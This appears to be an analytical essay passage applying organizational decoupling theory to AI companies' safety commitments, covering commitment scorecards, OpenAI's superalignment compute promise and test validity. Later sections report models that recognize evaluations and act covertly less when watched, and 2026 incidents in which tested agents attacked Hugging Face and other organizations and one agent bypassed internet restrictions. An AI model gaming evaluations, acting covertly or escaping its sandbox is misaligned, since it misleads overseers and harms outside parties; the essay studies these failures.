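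Promises of reform might work in the same way. Meyer and Rowan thought such promises were a poor way to resolve conflicting demands. Brunsson and Johan Olsen took a different view in a later book, which Skelley (2000) summarizes in *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration*. They argue that large organizations routinely undertake reforms, which bring legitimacy but seldom change much. Skelley finds the book useful but suspects it is fatalistic in a way that may not match reality.

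Compensation works only as long as people believe the talk. Christian points out that nobody takes an organization's goals seriously without some faith that they will have practical results, so the organization has to act on them now and then. It also can't announce that it has chosen hypocrisy as a strategy. Its own employees are best placed to expose the gap, and he argues that this inclines leaders to suppress internal criticism. He cites reports of this at the World Bank and the UN but calls the evidence anecdotal. A company whose staff can criticize the gap in public without punishment would have trouble relying on compensation for long.

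Christian also thinks that the staff's criticism tends to go wrong in one of two ways, neither of which is likely to change much. Naive critics demand that the organization do everything it says, which it couldn't do while also meeting the contradictory demands on it. Cynical critics blame the whole gap on their leaders' bad character.

### What one gap can show

Two probabilities precisely define the difference between compensation and decoupling. p1 is the probability that a firm takes an action if it has talked in favor of it, and p0 is the probability that the same firm would take the action if it had said nothing about it.

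- If p1 > p0, talk makes action more likely. This is implementation in the ordinary sense, in which people carry out what they said.
- If p1 = p0, talk makes no difference, and talk and action are decoupled.
- If p1 < p0, talk makes action less likely, which is compensation.

Suppose 100 AI companies are alike except that 50 declare that developers should delay a release when safety tests are unfinished, and 50 say nothing. Later, every company has a model ready before its tests are done. Fifteen of the silent companies delay, so p0 is 0.3. The table shows what the companies that made the declaration might do.

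| | Talking companies that delay | p1 | Silent companies that delay | p0 | Talking companies that do not delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 30 of 50 | 0.6 | 15 of 50 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Decoupling | 15 of 50 | 0.3 | 15 of 50 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Compensation | 5 of 50 | 0.1 | 15 of 50 | 0.3 | 45 |

In the compensation case, about 15 of the companies that made declarations would have delayed if they had kept quiet, but only five did. The declarations therefore prevented about ten delays. A campaigner who had persuaded the companies to make those declarations would have done more harm than good, whereas in the decoupling case she would have had no effect.

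Suppose an outsider knows about just one of these companies, which made the declaration and then released its model without waiting. There are 20 such companies even in the implementation case, where talk doubled the rate of delay. The gap is more common under compensation, so it is some evidence for it, but not very strong. Someone who began by thinking the three cases equally likely should now give compensation a probability of 45%, decoupling 35% and implementation 20%. The deeper problem is that nobody can observe what the same company would have done if it had kept quiet.

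The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's conduct after Amodei's September essay. To a reader who took the essay as a plea for slower progress, the release of Opus 5.5 ten days later looks like compensation, while the later delay in training looks like implementation. Outsiders don't know whether the company would have done either without the essay.

A gap between talk and action may also close later. Crilly and colleagues argue that decoupling can come from an organization's efforts to learn while it faces inconsistent and fast-changing demands. A company whose practice lags six months behind its declarations will look hypocritical until its practice catches up.

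Comparing many companies helps only if the ones that talk are otherwise similar to the ones that don't. Often they aren't, because outside pressure can cause both talk and action. Suppose that 50 of the 100 companies are under strong pressure from regulators and the public, and the other 50 are under little. In the first group, 40 companies make the declaration, but only 10 in the second group do.

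| | Talking companies that delay | Silent companies that delay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure | 20 of 40 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Weak pressure | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All companies | 21 of 50 (42%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Under the same pressure, companies that talk are less likely to delay than silent ones, as compensation predicts. But a researcher who ignores pressure and looks only at the bottom row will find that the companies that talk delay more often, so talk will seem to lead to action. Conversely, talk that has no effect will look like compensation if the companies least willing to delay are the quickest to make declarations because they have the most criticism to deflect.

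Legitimation can also mislead researchers. If a company decides to delay and then announces a principle that requires the delay, it will look as if it kept its word. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know whether the decision or the announcement came first.

### What would count against the theory

Brunsson's evidence is thin for such general claims, and his cases are Scandinavian. Skelley admires the work but says that it rests largely on case studies, each of which Brunsson interprets to support his hypotheses, and that Brunsson writes with more confidence than the cases may justify. Skelley also warns that the work offers few clear, measurable predictions.

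It is also unclear how far a theory of municipalities applies to companies. Unlike a company's engineers, town councillors are elected to represent opposing views. Brunsson himself argues that organizations that depend on action need their talk and decisions to match what they do, because they use both to coordinate the work. This suggests that an AI company would be less hypocritical than Runtown, at least about its products.

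Brunsson thought the theory would increasingly fit companies. In a passage of his book that Skelley quotes, he calls modern organizations public in "their ultimate dependence on public acceptance". Other researchers have since applied his categories outside local government. Snelson-Powell, Grosvold and Millington (2020) compared what British business schools said and decided about sustainability with what they taught their MBA students. Gentile, Wetzel and Wolf (2015), in *The non-sense of organizational morality*, used his theory in what they describe as an explorative case study of corporate social responsibility. But finding a difference between talk and action is easier than showing that the talk made action less likely.

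The closest thing to evidence for compensation may be Westphal and Zajac's finding that firms with an unused incentive plan became less likely to make other reforms. This would be expected under compensation, since the unused plan had apparently satisfied investors. But powerful chief executives could have caused both the failure to use the plans and the lack of other reforms.

A more serious worry is that the theory might explain any outcome. If a company's words and actions differ, Brunsson can say it is handling conflicting demands through hypocrisy. If they agree, he can say it has found a niche where the demands are consistent, or is in one of its periods of unity. Christensen and colleagues also object that Brunsson replaces one overly simple causal story with its opposite and plays down the chance that talk will change action over time. Some findings would still be hard to reconcile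 with his theory.

One finding that would count against Brunsson's theory is that conflict makes no difference to the gap between what companies say and what they do. The theory attributes hypocrisy to inconsistent demands, so companies whose constituencies disagree should have larger gaps than companies whose constituencies want the same thing. If the gaps were equally large, something else would have to be causing them, such as incompetence or a lack of money. Researchers would have to measure the disagreement before looking at the gaps, because otherwise they could always find some disagreement to explain a gap they already knew about.

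Evidence that talk satisfies no one would also count against compensation, which requires the people who wanted action to press less hard once they have heard the talk. They might instead press harder, because the company has given them a promise to hold it to. Some of Anthropic's critics have kept pressing, and AI safety experts were still calling Amodei's proposals inadequate in November, two months after his first essay. These experts are among the hardest people to satisfy, however, and the essay may have reassured others who pay less attention.

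A direct test of compensation would need companies to talk for reasons unrelated to their willingness to act. A law that made every developer publish a declaration about delaying releases would come fairly close to this. Researchers could compare how conduct changed at companies that published a declaration only because of the law and at companies that had already been making them. If the first group became more likely to delay releases, this would count against compensation, though Brunsson's earlier claim that organizations meet some demands by talk and others by action could still be true. The test would be imperfect because the law would probably also bring in inspectors, who might cause delays themselves, and because people may be less easily satisfied by a declaration they know was compulsory.

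## Safety policies that are adopted but not carried out

It should be easier to find out whether a company kept its promises than what it would have done without them, which nobody can observe. *Policy–practice decoupling* occurs when an organization adopts a policy but carries it out only partly or not at all. The unused incentive plans and share buybacks that Westphal and Zajac studied are examples, and researchers could find them in financial records. Most promises about AI safety leave no such record, so researchers have relied mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

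### Scoring sixteen companies

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

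In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording. They gave a company a point for an item if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what the item required. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

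The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers concerned with the safety of advanced AI, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score on this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the difference seems to come from one company, Palantir, which sells data software. Wang and colleagues judged that Palantir does not develop frontier models, and in their detailed scores they gave it all three points for weight security by default. Those points raise the signatories' total from 8 to 11 out of a possible 48, or from 16.7% to 22.9%. The lower figure is the better description, because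 Palantir had not shown that it protected anything.

Default points also inflate other scores. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them. But eight of the sixteen received all four points even though they make no models that produce audio or images. Without these 32 points and Palantir's three, the overall average falls from 53% to just under 50%. The effect on a single company can be much larger, since half of Palantir's 14 points were default points.

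The results fit the prediction that AI companies will follow their stated policies more closely where customers can judge the work. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Anthropic published evidence of a program to detect employees who might steal or leak its model weights. But the same pattern would appear if every company had kept all its promises and published only what helps sales.

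### What a published document proves

The companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, except in the commitment on public reporting. A company could therefore keep a promise and score zero. It could also earn a point by publishing a policy that it didn't follow.

Anthropic got the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a program for this, while OpenAI did not because the researchers found no evidence of one. The researchers inspected neither company, so the scores don't establish whether either one runs such a program.

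| Does the company have a working program? | Has it published a description? | Points in the study | Points after an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI has an undisclosed working program, its score for weight security should be full marks instead of two thirds, and its overall score should be 87% instead of 83%. If Anthropic's program existed only on paper, its score for weight security should be one third instead of two thirds, and its overall score should be 77% instead of 80%. Nothing in the study suggests that this is the case, but the study could not have detected it.

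Even if everything the companies published is true, their real average score for weight security could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, because any of the zeros might represent a promise that was kept but not disclosed. The top of that range is very unlikely, but companies do have a decent reason to stay silent about security, since a detailed account of their defenses would help a thief.

This method gives a full score to a company that describes a program it does not have, which is a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. It also makes a company appear to have broken a promise that it kept without saying so publicly. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how often they decouple. Scores of this kind can also fall when only disclosure has changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that transparency about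 foundation models (large models that others build on) declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

Vague promises are also hard to score. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about a quarter, even though they used the same criteria. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without saying what this involved. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. They also gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, which is mainly a policy document.

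A high score would not show that the commitments had changed anything either, since a company may have promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently because of it.

### Frameworks, pledges and grades

Governments obtained a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later reached twenty. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

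It is fairly easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had not published one by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, explains that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The promise therefore required little of those three companies, and in Brunsson's terms this looks more like legitimation than implementation, at least for them.

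Counting published frameworks also measures only how many companies have made promises, which is easier than keeping them. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model matters when a company has a product ready to sell and has found a risk that it cannot reduce. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would keep the promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. They considered evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grades in two of the areas, and whether it answered the survey, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities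 grow*.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

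Existential safety concerns whether a company is prepared to keep very powerful AI under control. Seven of the nine companies got a better grade for their frameworks than for existential safety, and the other two failed both. The experts graded companies against absolute standards, not against what each had promised, so the difference does not necessarily show decoupling. A company can get a low grade because it broke a good policy, followed a poor one, or never promised anything.

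The four companies that did not answer the survey also ranked in the bottom four. Companies that care less about safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, but the experts also had less evidence for giving them credit. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes developers who release their model weights, because customers can add the safety controls they need to those models. Axios notes that several of the experts have serious concerns about advanced AI, which may make the grades harsh but would not obviously explain why some companies rank above others.

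The written findings are more informative about decoupling than the grades. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. Without such a procedure, a company can hardly violate its framework by releasing a model that has crossed a threshold.

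Companies can also close the gap by promising less. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A company that drops such a pledge can no longer break it, so its compliance score could improve even if it trains and releases models as before. Conduct is therefore worth comparing with old promises as well as current ones.

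### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced superalignment, a project to find ways of keeping AI systems much smarter than people in line with human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead a new team with the researcher Jan Leike, and they hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI made the unusually precise promise that, over those four years, it would dedicate to the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by the day of the announcement.

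Computing power is expensive, and OpenAI also needed it to train new models and run ChatGPT, so keeping the promise required a sacrifice. Unlike a promise to protect children, it specified an amount, so someone with access to the company's records could in principle check whether OpenAI kept it.

The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that leaders had repeatedly turned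 down requests for more chips.

Altman responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That July, five US senators asked whether the company would honor its promise. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. He said the company had always intended this to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. He did not say how much computing OpenAI had used for this work so far.

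Kwon's version of the promise differs from the original in what counts as safety work and in what the 20% is a share of. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The original promise would then require 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI used 200 units in 2024, it could have given the superalignment team just 2.5% of that year's total and still been on schedule. Kwon's 20%, applied to that year, would require 40 units, but OpenAI could count a much wider range of work towards them.

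Kwon's claim about the original intention is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which said that the new team's work would add to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safer. But the four years had not ended when the team dissolved, and OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power later. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival. Still, he had led the team and was in a good position to know whether it was short of computing power. OpenAI probably did not keep the promise as most readers would have understood it, but without its records, outsiders cannot tell by how much it fell short.

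None of this affected OpenAI's score on the White House commitments, because the researchers used only what companies published about themselves. OpenAI also did not talk about safety any less. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 454 OpenAI documents dated between December 2015 and July 2025, 424 of them articles on its website. The words "safe" and "safety" appeared in those articles 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, the year the team broke up.

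These are raw counts, so part of the increase may come from OpenAI publishing more. The company also had more criticism to answer in 2024. And word counts don't show how much of the promised computing power OpenAI gave the team.

Wilfley and colleagues focused mainly on how seldom OpenAI mentions ethics. Only 16 of the 424 web articles used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most did so to describe a new compliance officer's previous job as chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. This is good evidence that the company prefers to discuss its responsibilities in terms of safety and risk, but not that it behaves less ethically than a company that mentions ethics often.

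### What staff report

Employees can see company practices that outsiders cannot. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology company workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers described policies, practices and outcomes as decoupled. They struggled to get attention while everyone else focused on the next product launch, and found it hard to express ethics in the numerical targets their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and raising an ethical problem could put them at considerable personal risk.

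Such workers often had to negotiate with product managers for resources, and would argue that an ethical measure also improved the product. That argument may work for fixing a model that treats users unfairly, but is less likely to work for a safeguard against a rare catastrophe.

Product managers have less freedom than their colleagues think. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar roles about generative AI. Other employees tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a product, but the managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set by people above them. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without special permission, but they needed support from the organization to run an audit or to delay a product, a step many safety frameworks depend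 on.

In the study, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organization had principles. This is some evidence against complete decoupling, in which principles would make no difference to practice. But the same people reported on both their organization and their own conduct, and conscientious managers may be more likely to notice that their organization has principles. The study also included people who merely used AI tools at work, so it is only indirect evidence about companies that train frontier models.

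Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people often work out what a principle requires only when they meet practical problems. Talk of a gap may also assume that everyone already knows what the principle requires. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where many participants are strongly committed to the cause. Some developers look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Two people who want to prevent harm could easily disagree about whether to use these signs.

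This is a good objection to treating every vague principle as a broken promise. It resembles what Crilly and colleagues called muddling through, and the scorers' disagreements about the White House commitments also support it. It applies less well to a promise of 20% of a company's computing power. That promise left some room for interpretation, but people did not need to learn through practice that a team was short of chips when its repeated requests for them went unmet.

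### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Critics often call a gap between principles and practice *ethics washing*, meaning the promotion of an image of responsibility for the sake of reputation. Smith and colleagues associate it with activities that cost little and barely affect the company's products. Writing a list of principles suits this purpose better than an internal audit. But they add that no activity is inherently ethics washing, since a list of principles can be the start of real change.

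The term implies that somebody intended the policy for show. Decoupling does not, since it can arise without any plan to deceive, as it did at the companies that were muddling through.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a different term for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little influence on decisions. He thinks competition can weaken oversight even when nobody rejects it. Reviewers may advise on a release but lack the power to stop it, and shorter schedules leave them less time to test the product. Responsibility may also be split between engineers, lawyers and policy staff, so that nobody can insist on a delay. Oversight can regain its influence if leaders change their priorities or regulators apply more pressure.

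Ethics suppression seems a useful idea, but the evidence for it is weak. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and published reports about their disputes. These sources can show that a review board exists, and sometimes that its members resigned, but they rarely show how often its objections changed a decision, which is what a loss of authority would affect. All four companies also face intense competition. To show that competition caused any loss of authority, Frimpong would need to compare them with similar companies under less pressure, or with their own conduct before the pressure increased.

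The superalignment promise could fit any of these descriptions. If OpenAI's leaders never meant to provide the computing power and made the promise to attract researchers or praise, it was ethics washing. If they meant to provide it but gave way when ChatGPT and new models needed the same chips, that is closer to ethics suppression, though the team did research and had no formal power over releases. Or perhaps nobody turned the percentage into a yearly budget, so each refusal seemed reasonable at the time. OpenAI's budgets and internal messages from 2023 would help distinguish these explanations. A plan to deliver the chips that was later abandoned would count strongly against ethics washing.

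## Safety policies that are followed but miss their purpose

An AI company could keep every promise in its safety framework, including running tests and publishing the results, and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that researchers had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked means–ends decoupling, even though it is more common and more consequential.

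Researchers use "ends" in two ways. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) uses it to mean an organization's own main goals. In this sense, a company's recycling program may run smoothly but fail to serve the ends because it contributes almost nothing to the business. Later researchers usually mean the policy's purpose, which for a recycling program would be less waste. Only the later meaning matters for AI safety, because a test that earns a developer nothing may still protect people.

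### How pressure opens another gap

Bromley and Powell claim that pressure for accountability tends to replace one kind of decoupling, in which organizations don't follow their policies, with another, in which they follow policies that don't achieve their purpose. When Meyer and Rowan wrote in the 1970s, people mostly trusted organizations to do what their policies said. Trust later declined and audits multiplied, so organizations had to show that they followed their policies. But inspectors can count completed procedures much more easily than they can measure whether the procedures help. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

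Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) found a similar contrast in their review of 60 articles, *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*. They associate policy–practice decoupling with weak monitoring and few sanctions, and means–ends decoupling with serious effort whose link to results is unclear. For example, the British police introduced part-time working but ended up with only slightly more part-time posts.

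Pressure might only reveal an existing problem, since nobody can see that a policy is useless until someone carries it out. More worryingly, pressure might make the work itself worse. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, report a case of this from their long-term study of an international development charity working in Southeast Asia.

People in donor countries wanted evidence that the charity managed aid well, so its British head office began counting how many people each project benefited. The Asian office had previously developed small projects suited to particular places. Outside consultants found that it now repeated existing projects to add a few thousand beneficiaries, and avoided advocacy because the people it benefited were harder to count. The region got more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved.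 The director for Asia said the work was a success "in the books" but that the office considered it a failure.

Ramoglou and colleagues use this single case to illustrate their argument rather than test it. Health may also have improved in ways nobody measured. But the charity changed which projects it chose after the new count was introduced, so the count did more than reveal an existing weakness.

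The people it served might have been better off if its staff had filled in the forms and otherwise worked as before. Ramoglou and colleagues think policymakers sometimes silently expect this. It would be risky in AI safety, because outsiders would struggle to tell a developer that ignores a useless test from one that ignores a useful one.

### Why strict rules can defeat their goal

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that this problem is hard to avoid in some fields. The paper studies voluntary sustainability standards, such as fair-trade coffee labels. It calls a field opaque when it is hard to observe what people do, work out what causes what, and measure the results.

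He first explains why people in such a field fail to comply. Many causes interact, so coffee farmers may not know which of their methods matter. Practices vary widely between farms, so they may copy the wrong ones. Buyers cannot see how the coffee is grown, so farmers can enjoy the benefits of the label without paying the costs of complying. A vague rule about "promoting social equity" will not change much under these conditions. To get real compliance, standard setters need concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives backed by monitoring, and training in standard methods.

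But the same conditions make strict rules bad at achieving their goal. A rule that solves one problem can create another when causes are entangled, and a rule that works in one place can fail where circumstances differ. Strict rules also stop people from using better methods that the rule-makers never thought of. Wijen therefore expects rules designed mainly for compliance to achieve less as a field becomes more opaque.

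His main example is the ban on child labor in many sustainability standards. Critics of Fairtrade, which runs one such standard, reported that many small farmers thought enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and its children's chances of going to school. A farmer who fully complied with the ban could then leave his children worse off.

Wijen argues that the remedies for the two gaps conflict, not that an organization must have one gap or the other. Strict rules prevent cheating but also useful adaptation, while flexible rules allow both. He suggests three ways to reduce the conflict. Rule writers can look for side effects first, and might then allow children in very poor regions to work limited hours if the employer also provides schooling. They can select and train participants who care about the goal and so need fewer rules. They can also combine a few universal principles with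 different rules for different settings.

This argument is theoretical. Some studies Wijen cites found that sustainability standards help, while others found little or no benefit. He limits the argument to opaque fields. In athletics, which is fairly transparent, he thinks strict drug tests need not undermine fair play.

Frontier AI safety is opaque in all three ways. Developers cannot fully predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior, they use different tests, and they do much of the work out of public view. Vague promises are hard to check, as the White House commitments showed. A government might respond by requiring every developer to run a fixed list of tests. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but the tests would soon become outdated, developers could train their models to pass them, and safety staff would have less time to investigate new dangers.

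The problem is easier for AI developers than for coffee farmers, who have to follow someone else's standard. Developers write their own safety frameworks and can replace a test when they find that it doesn't work, but they can also replace a demanding test with an easier one.

### Companies that adjust their methods

In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024) investigated why some companies' social responsibility programs achieve more than others'. They studied four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents, and identified 13 programs whose results they could assess. Most programs at two of the companies, which they call SouthMining and WaterCo, achieved their aims. Programs failed more often at the other two, NorthMining and TobaCo.

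SouthMining and WaterCo took what the researchers call an experimental approach. Local managers found out what was happening where a program operated, and the company adapted the program to what they found. NorthMining and TobaCo aimed for consistency. They gathered information centrally and used it to standardize their programs, with little regard for the effects. The table shows how many interviewees at each company expressed certain views.

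| Company | Means–ends decoupling | Lower-level managers are critical to the programs | Social responsibility raises profits | Social responsibility reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | Low | 8 of 22 | 7 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| WaterCo | Low | 5 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| NorthMining | High | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| TobaCo | High | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

Differences in outside pressure probably don't explain the results, since managers at all four companies mentioned regulators most often and competitors least. But managers may believe that social responsibility pays because their programs have worked, rather than the other way around. Benefiting the public is also harder for a tobacco company than for a water utility.

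Athanasopoulou and colleagues judged the programs' success by the opinions of managers and intended beneficiaries, and sided with the beneficiaries in the three cases where the two groups disagreed. This was sensible, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own programs. AI developers have a similar reason not to rely only on their own staff's opinion of whether their safeguards work.

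In an experimental approach to AI safety, a developer would watch how a model behaves after release and rewrite the tests that failed to predict that behavior. However, Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. A developer that changes its tests every few months may be learning from its mistakes or making its results impossible to compare.

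### Tests that a model can recognize

Running the promised tests lowers risk only if the results help predict how the model will behave after release and someone acts on them. Anthropic acted on its results when it released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards. It is less clear how well test results predict later behavior, because models can often detect when they are being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that models can recognize tests when asked to, but it doesn't show that they behave differently as a result.

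In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert action by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being tested, and could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. In 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

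Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognize 200 and misbehave in 10 of them, so the developer will measure a rate of 1%. Running a million tests would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this error. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, and the model will look half as dangerous as the first.

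Means–ends decoupling can occur when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The developer could run every test in its framework as promised, report the results accurately and still underestimate the danger. The tests would still be useful, since misbehavior by a model that recognizes a test reveals a real problem. A good result is less reassuring, and a developer that wants to rely on it needs more realistic tests or evidence from actual use.

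Publishing test results can help if it leads someone to a better decision. A government might demand more safeguards, a customer might limit what the model can access, or a rival might copy a useful test. A report that includes how often the model recognized that it was being tested is more helpful for these decisions than one that gives only the scores.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 the tests themselves caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

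METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These evaluations dated back to April.

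This looks like means–ends decoupling. Developers test their models' hacking abilities to keep the models from being used in attacks, but here the testing led to attacks. This resembles the side effects that worry Wijen, in which a measure against one problem creates another. It also happened at two companies, so it is harder to attribute to one team's carelessness.

But ordinary error may be a sufficient explanation. Tests of such capable agents were new, and mistakes in setting up an evaluation can be corrected next time. Both companies disclosed what had happened, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The evaluations also served their purpose by showing what the agents could and would do.

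Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to the term more generally. They argue that a policy that fails to achieve its goal is ineffective rather than decoupled. Decoupling was originally an idea about how organizations keep their legitimacy, whereas ineffectiveness calls for technical solutions such as better design. They add that goals change as people learn what they can achieve, so a policy may have no fixed goal to be decoupled from. This second argument is less persuasive for AI safety, since keeping agents out of other people's computers is a fairly stable goal. But they are right that a failed safeguard does not show that a company adopted it for appearances.

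The incidents could also be a form of policy–practice decoupling. If a company's rules required it to isolate the agents and its staff failed to do so, the company did not fully carry out its policy, even though nobody meant to evade it. If the staff followed the rules and the agents still got out, the rules were inadequate. Anthropic's admission that it set up the evaluations incorrectly suggests the first explanation, at least in its case.

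Checking whether the developer measures outcomes is one way to distinguish means–ends decoupling from ordinary error. For these evaluations, a relevant outcome is whether the agents stayed where they were supposed to. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim made it public. This suggests that OpenAI was not monitoring that outcome closely enough, though tracing an attack can take time.

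Another question is whether the developer changes its policy when the outcomes are bad. The changes also have to work, because Bromley and Powell expect organizations with means–ends decoupling to reform themselves constantly. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, this time during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI responded faster than in July, stopping the training run and reporting the incident within days, but its safeguards had failed again.

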